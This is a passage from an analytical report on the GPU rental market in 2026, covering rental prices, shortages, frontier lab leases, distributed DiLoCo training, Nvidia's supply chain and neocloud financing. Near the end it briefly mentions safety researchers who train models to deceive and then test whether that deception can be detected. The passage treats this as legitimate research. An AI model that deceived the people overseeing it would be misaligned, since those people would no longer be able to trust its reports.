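Other differences come from what each index covers. Compute Desk (2026) uses private deals for large, reserved blocks of chips. S&P Global Energy covers on-demand and spot rentals that providers offer publicly in the United States. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and providers each month about one-year contracts and checks their answers against actual deals. These are different products, so their prices are likely to differ.

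Location matters too. In November 2026, the start-up Liquid Compute, which tracks over 200 providers, many with operations in Asia, put the price of a B300 at $7.19 per GPU-hour, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Late that month, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave $10.85, about 50% more. Some of the gap may be because providers in Asia had just lost many of their Chinese customers to the new US rule and had spare chips, and the rest may come from differences in the two companies' methods.

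The price a particular customer would pay depends on the size and length of the rental. Someone who wants 64 chips for a week will pay close to the advertised price, but a contract index is a better guide for thousands of chips over a year. The earlier cost estimates use $3 per GPU-hour, which is close to the EconoTimes reading of $2.95 for an H100 in late November but below most of the short-term offers in the first table.

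### Getting thousands of chips at short notice

In early 2026, customers who could afford to rent GPUs often couldn't find any available. SemiAnalysis, which helps AI developers find clusters, found that providers had sold out of on-demand capacity for every type of GPU. When its staff looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers they asked had nothing left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to come online before August or September. Some of the largest neoclouds stopped renting out single machines, and some customers divided up their clusters and sublet the parts.

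SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges rentals, so it benefits when people believe chips are hard to find. Its account is still credible, because AWS, Nebius and Together AI all raised their prices in the following months.

Shortages affect some customers much more than others. On-demand prices change slowly, so in a shortage providers can choose among applicants, and they prefer those who sign for longer and pay more in advance. A start-up that wants 4,000 chips for two months is among the least attractive customers, and in a tight market it can get less than the maximum cluster sizes that providers advertise.

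Large blocks of GPUs are sometimes offered for rent, but they go quickly. In October 2026, a trader in China leased out a batch of 128 H200 machines for delivery in about 20 days, and a second batch of 256 also became unavailable within about a week. The report of these batches, Shanghai Metals Market's *[SMM Computing Power Midday Review] H200 near-spot leased at 127,000*, gives prices per "unit", and its conversions from hourly to monthly prices imply eight chips per unit, or 1,024 chips in the first batch and 2,048 in the second. Either batch is large enough for a serious training run.

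Shortages can also ease quickly. Ronit Jain, who runs Liquid Compute, told Bloomberg in November 2026 that Asian providers were trying to rent their spare chips to American customers. His company's index for the B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October.

This changes how much any one provider matters. When everyone is sold out, a developer whom one provider turns away may wait months for another. With idle chips on the market, the same refusal might cost the developer a few days. An assessment of a provider should therefore say which month's market it assumes. (Whether high prices also lead manufacturers to make more chips is a separate matter.)

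### How frontier developers rent

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. OpenAI gets most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic has relied mainly on Google and Amazon. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million. OpenAI's computing capacity drew 1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.2 gigawatts two years earlier. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

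SemiAnalysis describes the typical deal on this scale as a four- or five-year lease for 50 or 100 megawatts of capacity, and sometimes more. A site of that size holds about 24,000 to 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The developer helps design the cluster, including its storage and network, and usually runs its own software on the bare machines. A signed lease makes it easier for the provider to borrow money for the hardware.

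OpenAI's agreement with CoreWeave is the best-known example. The companies signed a five-year contract worth up to $11.9 billion in March 2025, then added up to $4 billion in May and up to $6.5 billion in September, for a total of up to $22.4 billion. Spread evenly over five years, that total would rent about 170,000 H100s continuously at $3 per GPU-hour.

SpaceX, which bought xAI, became a large provider in 2026 by renting its data centres to xAI's competitors. According to Sen, in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*, Anthropic has committed up to $120.5 billion through 2029 and will pay $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Google pays about $920 million a month under a separate deal. SpaceX charges smaller customers $10 to $12 per GPU-hour for Blackwell chips. At $10, Anthropic's monthly payment would rent about 425,000 chips, and probably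 more, since large customers tend to pay less. These deals seem looser than CoreWeave's take-or-pay contracts, as Musk has called them relatively short-term and said either side can end them.

One SpaceX cluster is a partial exception to the rule that only frontier developers get frontier-scale hardware. Sen reports that Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and that SpaceX is looking for new tenants from early 2027 at around $5 per GPU-hour. The report is second-hand, and none of the companies had commented. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so a single tenant could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP there in about 58 days, for roughly $350 million. Few organisations have that much to spend on one model, and any that do would have to negotiate directly with SpaceX.

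It isn't always obvious who uses a neocloud's chips, because a hyperscaler sometimes leases them and then rents them to an AI developer. The neocloud gets a customer with excellent credit, and the hyperscaler takes a share of the revenue. Microsoft, for example, rents chips from neoclouds and passes some on to its own customers. Anyone assessing a neocloud should therefore ask who trains on the machines as well as who pays for them.

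The frontier developers also reduce the supply left for customers who want much smaller clusters. SemiAnalysis reports that the developers have been taking shorter contracts to supplement their main sites and renewing leases on older H100s and H200s, which would otherwise have returned to the market.

### Joining small rentals into one run

Suppose a developer can't find 1,024 chips in one place but can rent 64 in each of 16 places. Could it train one model on all of them?

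With ordinary training methods, which share updates after every step, the network would make this hopeless. A model with 70 billion parameters has 140 gigabytes of updates, at two bytes per parameter, which is 1,120 gigabits:

- at 1 gigabit per second, a good office internet connection: 1,120 ÷ 1 = 1,120 seconds, or almost 19 minutes
- at 3.2 terabits per second, the network in SF Compute's early offer: 1,120 ÷ 3,200 = 0.35 seconds

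If the 1,024 chips process 4 million tokens per step at 40% utilisation, the calculations for one step take about four seconds. On the fast network, sharing the updates adds less than a tenth to that. Over the internet connection, the chips would work for four seconds and then wait for 19 minutes, so they would be idle more than 99% of the time. (Both sharing times are on the low side, since combining updates from many machines usually means sending more than one copy of the data.)

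DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, gets around this by sharing updates less often. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, describes how it developed from an older method in which separate copies of a model train alone for a while before averaging their parameters. In DiLoCo:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own portion of the data.
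2. Each site trains its copy alone for a number of steps, say 50.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the start.
4. The sites average these changes, apply the average to the shared model, and begin again from there.

In the example, the chips would now work for about 205 seconds between exchanges but still wait 1,120 seconds for each one, so they would be busy only 15% of the time. Compression removes most of this wait. Each site sends a much smaller version of its changes, saves what it left out, and adds it to the next update. If compression makes the updates 150 times smaller, each exchange takes about 7.5 seconds and the chips are busy 96% of the time.

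A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in parts while training continues, so the chips hardly have to wait. Decoupled DiLoCo, from 2026, can combine different kinds of chip in one run and keep going when some fail, both of which would help a developer with a mixed collection of rentals.

Researchers have trained models this way, though none near the frontier. In late 2024, Prime Intellect, which later ran Arcee's cluster, trained the 10-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-1 on machines on three continents. The largest well-documented example by 2026 seems to be Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Rahman reports that its machines spent 94.5% of their time calculating, and that its developers compressed the updates by a factor of 146 with almost no loss of quality.

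Chips can be busy and still waste computation. Copies of a model that train separately grow less alike, and the average of several good models may be worse than any of them. Rahman compares this to two people walking down parallel valleys, where the point halfway between them may be on top of the hill.

Rahman's model multiplies several losses together. For a model with 250 billion parameters that shares updates every 50 steps, the long gaps between exchanges waste about 9% of the computing, and compression wastes about 1%. Averaging many copies usually wastes the most, between 10% and 85% depending on the number of copies and the size of the model. For small sites with slow home-style internet connections, about 80% of the computing is useful overall with two sites, 60% with seven and 37% with 34.

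Each site normally also has to hold the whole model, so small sites push the developer towards a smaller model trained on more data than is ideal for its size. In the 34-site case, this wastes more than a third of the remaining computing power. These figures come from Rahman's simulation, which is based on published experiments, but its largest cases go well beyond anything researchers have tried. Rahman considers the assumptions for those cases mostly pessimistic, so the real losses could be smaller.

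Some developers might use such methods to avoid rules that apply only to large clusters, and Rahman recommends countermeasures.

Combining a few large rentals wastes much less computing power than combining many small ones. Four clusters of 1,024 H100s would supply about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. If 70% of that were useful, which is a guess between Rahman's figures for two and seven sites, the developer would get the equivalent of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly enough to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. A provider with 1,000 chips could therefore contribute to a run that it couldn't host alone. However, the developer would need engineers who can keep four clusters working together, and few people have done that.

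Single machines are far less useful for this. A machine with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, little more than half of what training a 70-billion-parameter model usually takes. A developer who rented hundreds of separate machines on a marketplace would have to limit the model to about 40 billion parameters or split each copy across several machines, which would mean sending much more data over the internet.

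Rahman notes that further training and reinforcement learning are easier to spread across sites than pre-training. In reinforcement learning, separate machines can produce the model's attempts independently and send back only the results, as long as they occasionally receive an updated copy of the model. A marketplace of scattered machines is poorly suited to pre-training a large model, but it could supply much of the computing for this later stage.

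## Tracing whether a provider causes more chips to be made

If chip factories are already full, a provider that buys 10,000 GPUs may only be taking chips that another company would have bought. Pass-through is the share of an order that becomes extra production. For a single provider ordering in late 2026, pass-through was probably close to zero for the following year and a good deal higher after that.

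### From an order to a working chip

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other companies to make them. An order for GPUs leads to work at each of these steps:

1. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, as do recent AI chips from Google and Amazon.
2. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips that can supply a GPU with data quickly enough.
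3. TSMC and its partners mount the GPU and its memory close together in one package and test the result. TSMC's method for this "advanced packaging" is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate".
4. Other manufacturers assemble the packages into servers.
5. The provider installs the servers in a building with enough electricity and cooling.

### Which steps ran short in 2025 and 2026

In Nvidia's November results (Nvidia, 2025), Jensen Huang, then the company's chief executive, said "Cloud GPUs are sold out." On that day's earnings call, an analyst asked him whether power, financing, memory or chip factories would limit growth most. According to VectorShift, a site that summarises such calls, he replied that all of them were constraints at Nvidia's scale, but that planning could solve each one.

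The shortage continued through 2026. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Nvidia said customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double in the financial year ending in January 2028. It expected sales growth of only about 70% because it couldn't get enough supply, and it expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that year.

The supply of wafers is slow to expand because TSMC has to build and equip new cleanrooms before it can make many more. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* reports SemiAnalysis's forecast that demand would exceed TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity in the second half of 2026 and that TSMC would need at least two years to catch up. Until then, TSMC can divert wafers from other products to AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that diverting a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers used for smartphones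 would yield about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs.

Packaging was also short, and in July TSMC described its CoWoS packaging capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Supply had eased little by September, with Nvidia and Apple still taking most of TSMC's advanced capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

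But packaging can grow faster than wafer production. Industry estimates in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put TSMC's packaging capacity at just over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026, with a target of 227,000 in 2027. The equipment now takes up to eight months to arrive, up from three to six. Rubin may also need up to seven times the testing time of the generation that includes the H100, which would tie up test machines.

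If packaging capacity doubles and Nvidia's sales grow by only 70%, something besides packaging is probably limiting sales too. Rivals may also get a larger share of the packaging capacity. Yang (2026) reports in *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share to rise in 2027 and Nvidia's to fall.

High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary memory, so manufacturers give up a lot of other production to make it. Nvidia said in August that memory prices had risen more than it expected and would rise further in 2027.

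| Step | Situation in 2026 | Time needed to expand |
|---|---|---|
| 3-nanometre wafers | Demand above capacity | At least two years to catch up |
| Advanced packaging | Short throughout the second half | Up to eight months for equipment, with capacity due to double in 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Scarce, with prices still rising | Usually years for a new factory, less for converting existing lines |
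| Sites with power and a building | Buyers must plan well ahead | Often two to three years |

When asked to rank the constraints, Huang said only that the entire supply chain was "challenged". Nvidia benefits when customers believe chips are scarce, because they order earlier. But it also warned investors that memory costs would reduce its profit margin, and it has little reason to invent bad news for them.

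### How Nvidia decides who waits

When demand exceeds supply, a company can raise its price until enough buyers give up, or keep the price lower and ration. Nvidia says it rations, as Huang explained in April 2026 (Liang, *Nvidia says GPU allocation follows first-come, first-served principle, not highest bidder*). According to the chip industry forum SemiWiki, Nvidia looks at a customer's forecast and purchase orders, checks whether its data centre is ready, and then goes by the date of the order, so a customer with no finished site may have to wait.

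thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, calls this account seemingly disingenuous. Nvidia also has a commercial reason to favour smaller buyers. Evan Conrad, who runs SF Compute, argued in 2025 that Nvidia doesn't want four or five giant customers who could dictate its prices. If he is right, Nvidia may give neoclouds chips that a hyperscaler would have bought.

There is better evidence that Nvidia's prices were below what buyers would have paid. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia honoured the prices in existing orders although its own costs had risen. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that some customers renewing rentals of older chips agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. A provider that can charge those rates would probably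 have paid Nvidia more for its next batch.

### How many extra chips an order produces

It's easiest to start with a market where the price is free to move. Suppose buyers purchase *Q* chips a year, and a provider then orders *q* more, whatever the price. The price rises by a small fraction, *x*, and two things follow:

- Manufacturers make more chips: extra production = supply elasticity × *x* × *Q*
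- Other buyers purchase fewer: chips given up = |demand elasticity| × *x* × *Q*

Supply elasticity is the percentage by which production rises when the price rises by 1%. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which purchases change after the same price increase. It's normally negative, so the formula uses its absolute value.

Every chip the provider receives is either newly made or given up by someone else. Therefore:

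*q* = (supply elasticity + |demand elasticity|) × *x* × *Q*

Dividing the extra production by *q* cancels both *x* and *Q*:

pass-through = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + |demand elasticity|)

Suppose the market is 10 million chips a year and a provider orders 10,000 more. If the supply elasticity is 0.1 and the demand elasticity is −1, the price rises by about 0.09%. Manufacturers make about 900 extra chips and other buyers give up about 9,100. With a supply elasticity of 2, the price rises by only 0.03%, manufacturers make about 6,700 extra chips, and other buyers give up about 3,300.

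The results depend heavily on both elasticities. This table shows the extra chips from an order of 10,000:

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity −0.5 | Demand elasticity −1 | Demand elasticity −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,700 | 900 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 3,300 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 8,000 | 6,700 | 5,000 |

These elasticities are assumptions. TSMC's packaging plans are weak evidence about the elasticity of supply. If capacity more than doubles while the price rises by 20%, the implied elasticity is above 4. But TSMC hasn't confirmed the price rise, it would have built some of the capacity anyway, and wafer capacity takes longer to add. A long-run elasticity of 2 for the whole supply chain seems possible, but so does a much lower one.

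### Why timing changes the answer

Within a few months, manufacturers can make only small adjustments, such as improving yields or diverting wafers from phone chips, but over several years they can build factories. Supply elasticity therefore starts low and rises over time, and pass-through rises with it.

Rationing can bring the short-run figure to zero. If Nvidia keeps its price fixed and has already sold everything it can make, a new order doesn't raise the price, so it neither gives manufacturers a reason to produce more this month nor prices out rival buyers. The provider either joins the queue or takes a place that another customer would have had. The formula doesn't describe this case because it assumes that the price adjusts.

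The queue can still affect later production. Nvidia shares its forecasts with its suppliers and signs contracts for components and factory capacity years ahead. According to Tom's Hardware, these commitments grew from $119 billion in spring 2026 to $279 billion in summer and $390 billion in October. The most recent total falls due as follows:

| Nvidia's financial year | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
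| Rest of the year ending January 2027 | $69 billion |
| Year ending January 2028 | $203 billion |
| Year ending January 2029 | $92 billion |
| Later years | $26 billion |

About 70% of the total is for components and capacity due by January 2028, so much of the production for that period was already settled. Some change is still possible. Between August and November, Nvidia raised its growth forecast for the year from 70% to 75%, citing stronger demand and extra capacity it expected to secure. But a new order in late 2026 would have more influence on plans for 2028 and beyond.

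A single order of 10,000 chips may not have even that effect. Factory owners build for demand they expect to continue, so the long-run elasticity applies to a provider that will probably keep ordering 10,000 chips every year. A provider that buys only once mostly takes chips that would have gone to another buyer.

Even the higher result is small beside the world's total. If each extra chip equals one H100, then 6,700 of them add about 0.03% to a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents. Suppose that gave frontier developers 0.03% more computing power too. By the rough formula for months gained, they would move forward by about two hours. (Newer chips count for several H100s each, so the real figure could be several times larger and still be trivial.)

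### What a marketplace can add without buying chips

A marketplace that owns no GPUs places no orders with Nvidia, but it can still put more computing power to use by finding renters for idle machines. If occupancy across 10,000 chips rises from 50% to 70%, that is equivalent to putting 2,000 more chips to work. Over a year, this adds 17.5 million GPU-hours, or about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

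This is more than twice the short-run effect of a neocloud that orders 10,000 chips and causes manufacturers to make 900 extra. Marketplaces own less hardware, but they can have an effect before factories make more chips.

If the owners would otherwise have used a competing marketplace and reached 65% occupancy, this marketplace added only 500 chips' worth of work. In a severe shortage, there may also be few idle machines to find. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its chips were "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". This is a sales claim, but it fits a market where providers had run out of stock.

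More use of existing chips can also reduce orders for new ones. The extra 2,000 working chips push rental prices down a little, and some companies then rent instead of buying. In the earlier examples, the same formula gives:

- Short run: production falls by about 180 chips, leaving a net gain of 1,820.
- Long run: production falls by about 1,330 chips, leaving a net gain of 670.

If buyers are queuing for Nvidia's chips at a fixed price, production doesn't fall, because the next buyer takes any chip that someone no longer wants. The whole gain of 2,000 then remains. So rationing preserves the occupancy effect but removes the effect of buying chips.

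Resale can instead lead to more chips being made, because it makes long commitments less risky. Suppose a start-up commits to renting 1,024 H100s for a year at $2.80 per GPU-hour but needs them for only six months. It pays about $25 million, or $5.60 for each GPU-hour it uses. If it can resell the other six months at $2 per GPU-hour, it gets back about $9 million, and its cost falls to $3.60 per GPU-hour used. Some customers who would have refused the contract without the option to resell will sign it, and their provider can then order more chips.

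Forward contracts, in which a customer agrees today on a price for GPU time it will use later, could help in a similar way. This protects the customer if prices rise and lets the provider know part of its future income. A futures contract is a standardised version traded on an exchange. The hosts of the 2025 interview with SF Compute's Conrad described the goal as making GPU time tradable like oil or soybeans, so that buyers and sellers could protect themselves against price swings.

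Selling GPU-hours in advance might increase chip orders, mainly by helping providers get loans. Lenders usually want a provider to have one large, reliable customer signed up for years. A provider that could sell next year's GPU-hours to hundreds of small customers might get a loan without such a customer. But a forward market needs enough buyers and sellers who trust that one GPU-hour is much like another, and clusters differ in their networks and reliability. There is little evidence so far that resale or forward trading has changed how many chips Nvidia sells.

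### The case that neoclouds increase orders

Neoclouds can lead investors to fund chips with money they might otherwise have put into property or government bonds. Usually, a neocloud signs a long contract with a customer and borrows most of the money for the hardware. It repays the loan from the customer's rent, and the lender can take the GPUs if the neocloud defaults.

If lenders finance 75% of the cost, a neocloud with $100 million of its own can buy $400 million of hardware. The loan terms depend mostly on the tenant, because lenders assume that Microsoft will pay its rent but worry that a new start-up won't. Conrad says CoreWeave concentrated on long contracts with large customers because low-risk tenants meant cheaper loans.

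Dagens PS's *Neocloud-jättarna är tungt belånade*, a Swedish account of an Economist article, reports that the five largest listed neoclouds owed about $61 billion in loans, four times as much as a year earlier. Their debt therefore grew by around $46 billion in a year, though not all of that money went to Nvidia.

Nvidia also helps neoclouds buy its products. It has invested in several, including CoreWeave and Nebius. It has promised that until April 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave can't sell, according to The Daily Upside's *Is CoreWeave’s Tapestry of Debt Unraveling?*. It has also guaranteed some neoclouds' data-centre leases, which means that Nvidia pays the landlord if the neocloud stops paying, as Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026) explains.

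In 2026 Nvidia also began agreeing to pay for part of a data centre's capacity if nobody else does, which satisfies the banks, according to Fortune (2026). In return, Nvidia takes a share of rental income above the guaranteed amount. For example, if Nvidia guarantees $100 million a year and the neocloud earns only $70 million, Nvidia pays the missing $30 million. If the neocloud earns $160 million, Nvidia takes part of the extra $60 million. The neocloud can then rent to many smaller customers and still get a loan, much as it could with a forward market.

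These orders may help to justify new factories. Nvidia's sales to what it calls AI clouds, industrial and enterprise customers reached $47.5 billion in the quarter ending October 2026, up 195% in a year. Sales to hyperscalers were $60.1 billion, up 71%. The first group therefore accounted for about 56% of the year's growth in data-centre sales.

Nvidia spends heavily to expand its suppliers' capacity. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* describes agreements worth almost $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and billions more in investment at SPIL, another packaging company. Kinsus is due to expand the capacity it reserves for Nvidia's substrates, the boards that packaged chips sit on, to more than 3.5 times its previous size. These commitments would be riskier if Nvidia had only a few customers who might all cut spending in the same quarter.

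### The case that larger buyers would have taken the same chips

The companies with the most money still wanted more chips than they could get. AWS alone agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between summer 2026 and mid-2028. Nvidia expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Hyperscalers were also renting from neoclouds because their own data centres weren't enough. If a neocloud hadn't bought its chips, a hyperscaler could have bought some of them instead of renting them.

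Nvidia's forecasts allow a rough test. If we count its sales in the year ending January 2027 as 100 units, its August forecast for the following year works out to 170 units of supply and 200 units of demand.

- A provider that accounts for 1% of demand wants 2 units. If it disappears, the other customers still want 198, and Nvidia sells all 170.
- If neoclouds together account for 20% of demand, which is only an assumption, they want 40 units. If they all disappear, the others want 160, and Nvidia has 10 units left over.

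A single GPU rental provider may have no effect on near-term chip production even though providers as a group do. If the whole group disappeared, many of its customers would get computing power another way. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all rent from CoreWeave and would presumably try to replace the capacity they lost.

The demand forecast may also be too high. When buyers expect a shortage, they sometimes order more than they need, hoping to get enough. If this excess made up half of Nvidia's unmet demand, the gap would be 15 units instead of 30, which is still far more than any ordinary neocloud buys.

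The company filings weaken some of the opposing evidence. Nvidia's guarantees came to as much as $118 billion in October 2026, but $105 billion was for one campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. Its special agreements with neoclouds totalled $32 billion, less than a third of one quarter's data-centre sales. Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) gives Nvidia's shareholdings as $109.7 billion, but these are in all kinds of companies, and Nvidia had put nearly $50 billion into frontier AI developers.

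The investor Tunguz (2026) also counts Nvidia's longer payment terms as support for AI start-ups and neoclouds. But Nvidia attributes the change to large purchases by certain "investment-grade" customers, which lenders consider safe, and most neoclouds aren't among them. Nvidia and six investment firms have also announced planned funds, meant to raise over $500 billion from outside investors, but these are mainly for frontier developers rather than neoclouds.

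Sales figures for the group that includes neoclouds also cover industrial companies and other businesses, and IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027* reports that some of the latest growth came from AI developers starting to build their own data centres. The figures therefore don't directly show how much of the growth came from neoclouds.

Electricity is a weak point in the argument about larger buyers. A hyperscaler can afford another 10,000 chips and still have no building ready with enough electricity to run them. According to Dagens PS, many neoclouds began as cryptocurrency miners and converted their data centres for AI. If such a company converts a site that nobody else would have used, chips can run there instead of sitting in a warehouse. The company then increases the computing power in use without causing more chips to be made.

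Nvidia expected neoclouds to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. An assessor should therefore ask where a provider's electricity came from. A provider that leased a finished data centre that Microsoft also wanted added little capacity, but one that spent three years getting a neglected site connected to the grid may have added a lot. Without that provider, the chips would still have been sold, but perhaps to a buyer who lacked the power to run them.

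### What happened when lenders pulled back

In October 2026, lenders and investors lost confidence in several neoclouds. The Business Times' *Cracks emerge in AI borrowing boom* reports that lenders and investors saw a more than 60% chance that CoreWeave would fail to meet its obligations. CoreWeave rents buildings for 15 years or more and rents out the computing capacity for shorter periods, so it could lose its customers and still owe the rent. According to The Daily Upside, its latest quarterly revenue more than doubled to nearly $2.6 billion, but its loss also more than doubled, to $626 million, largely because of interest.

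The trouble spread beyond CoreWeave. Asianet Newsable's *Nebius CEO Admits Neocloud Financing Has Tightened* reports that Arkady Volozh, the head of Nebius, said debt markets and asset-backed loans had temporarily dried up. Nebius turned to advance payments from customers and took a $3.5 billion loan from Citi that is due within a year.

Larger companies could still borrow. SpaceX said it had arranged $40 billion of debt, mainly for GPUs due to arrive in the first half of 2027, according to Financial Express' *Elon Musk issues warning to neoclouds*. Meta and Alphabet also kept borrowing heavily, at only modestly higher interest rates.

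On 17 November, Nvidia forecast higher revenue for the next quarter and raised its growth forecast for the following year. If neoclouds were essential to its near-term sales, it should have become more cautious. Its forecasts are what one would expect if other customers were waiting to buy any chips the neoclouds couldn't afford.

The evidence isn't conclusive, though. Nvidia's quarter ended on 25 October, before the credit trouble could have affected many deliveries, and customers had placed their orders months earlier. The $130 billion forecast for the next quarter includes an extra week, so it is only about 4% higher per week than the quarter before, although Nvidia had beaten its previous forecast by almost $8 billion. The increase in supply commitments came mainly from long-term contracts for memory, which Nvidia had presumably negotiated well before October.

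The longer-term effect could be larger. Nvidia's agreements with neoclouds fell from $36 billion to $32 billion in a quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Some of these agreements will shrink or lapse if the neoclouds fail to raise money and finish their data centres on time. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim head after Huang left in November, promised to keep supporting neoclouds, but more selectively. She also said Nvidia would put its suppliers first, so some money that might have helped a neocloud buy GPUs may go into making more GPUs.

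Customers still wanted capacity. IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda during the year. The article summarises an analysis by the research firm GlobalData, which warns that neoclouds may not be able to deliver what they have sold if lenders withdraw. Anthropic would then probably look for the same capacity elsewhere, and might have to wait longer for it.

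If demand for AI fell and there were no queue for chips, there might be nobody to take a cancelled order, and Nvidia would eventually cut production. GlobalData also warns that Nvidia's support for its own customers could spread losses among chipmakers, neoclouds and lenders at once. A neocloud's orders therefore affect production most when chips are plentiful, which they weren't in 2026.

If a neocloud goes bankrupt, its lenders can take the GPUs that secured their loans and sell them or rent them to someone else, perhaps after some months of confusion. Shutting down a provider such as CoreWeave would therefore remove little computing power permanently. It would reduce the number of chips made mainly if other buyers didn't replace the provider's orders for 2028 and later.

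## Identifying which developers gain compute they could not otherwise get

A provider decides who uses its chips, so it can affect which developers are able to train large models even if it doesn't cause more chips to be made. Suppose Nvidia sells 10,000 GPUs to a neocloud in Malaysia instead of one in Texas. The Texan company would have rented them to a bank, but the Malaysian one rents them to a Chinese developer that Nvidia isn't allowed to supply. One more developer can then train a large model, although the world's total computing power is the same.

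### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders can train more capable models than anyone has before. The paper's example is GPT-3, which cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. At that price, a developer with $460,000 could train a model that matches GPT-3, and one with $4.6 million could train something better.

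In a longer version of the paper, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) put this into a formula:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(investment))

The inner function, *f*ₕ, turns dollars into FLOP and depends on the price and speed of hardware. The outer function, *f*ₐ, turns FLOP into performance and depends on algorithms. Both improve over time, and the model assumes for simplicity that every developer benefits equally.

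Rental can change *f*ₕ for one developer and not another. The assumption of equal benefit fails under US export rules, which are designed to let barred developers buy few or none of the best chips. A barred developer that rents abroad gets roughly as many FLOP per dollar as everyone else.

Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to be the first to discover most of the dangerous abilities, and they argue that society's defences depend on how long those abilities take to spread. A provider that helps a leading developer go further therefore brings discovery forward, while one that widens access shortens the time between discovery and spread.

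Some specialised models need so little compute that neither effect depends on rental. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took only 10²⁰ FLOP. That is about 70 GPU-hours on H100s, which would cost $210 at $3 per hour.

### Frontier developers

A frontier developer that loses one supplier still has several others. If a neocloud that rents 20,000 H100s to Anthropic closed, Anthropic would lose about 1.7% of its roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. By the rough formula for months gained, that would set Anthropic back four or five days, or about one day if it could replace three-quarters of the chips.

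A larger supplier such as CoreWeave matters more. Its contracts with OpenAI would pay for about 170,000 H100s, a tenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Losing all of them without replacement would set OpenAI back by about four weeks. The frontier as a whole might be delayed less, because Anthropic or Google would probably rent some of those chips.

A provider that rents to these companies gives them no compute they could not otherwise get, since they can already train. But if every provider refused them at once, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose access to much of their compute, because they own few chips.

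### Start-ups, universities and safety researchers

For smaller developers, short rentals may be the only way to use a large cluster. Suppose a university group wants to test whether a safety technique that works on a tiny model still works on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens. Training the larger model takes 4.2 × 10²² FLOP, or about 29,000 GPU-hours.

- On one machine with eight H100s, the run takes five months.
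- On 256 rented H100s, it takes less than five days and costs about $88,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.
- Buying 256 H100s, at an assumed $30,000 each, costs $7.7 million before the group has paid for a network or a building.

Some start-ups also train on clusters they could not afford to buy. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 2,048 B300s. The Japanese provider Datasection paid about $52,000 per B300 for a large order, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*, a Russian account of Financial Times reporting. At that price, Arcee's cluster would have cost about $107 million, more than twice all the money the company had raised.

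Safety researchers particularly need their own computing power. Some, for instance, train a model to deceive and then test whether other people's methods can detect the deception. They usually can't do this through a company's chatbot, because they have to retrain the model, as Lermen and colleagues did with Llama 2, and examine its internal workings.

Some academic projects don't need a commercial provider. Swiss universities trained Apertus on Alps, a national supercomputer. But developers usually have to apply for time on public machines, and a start-up may not qualify.

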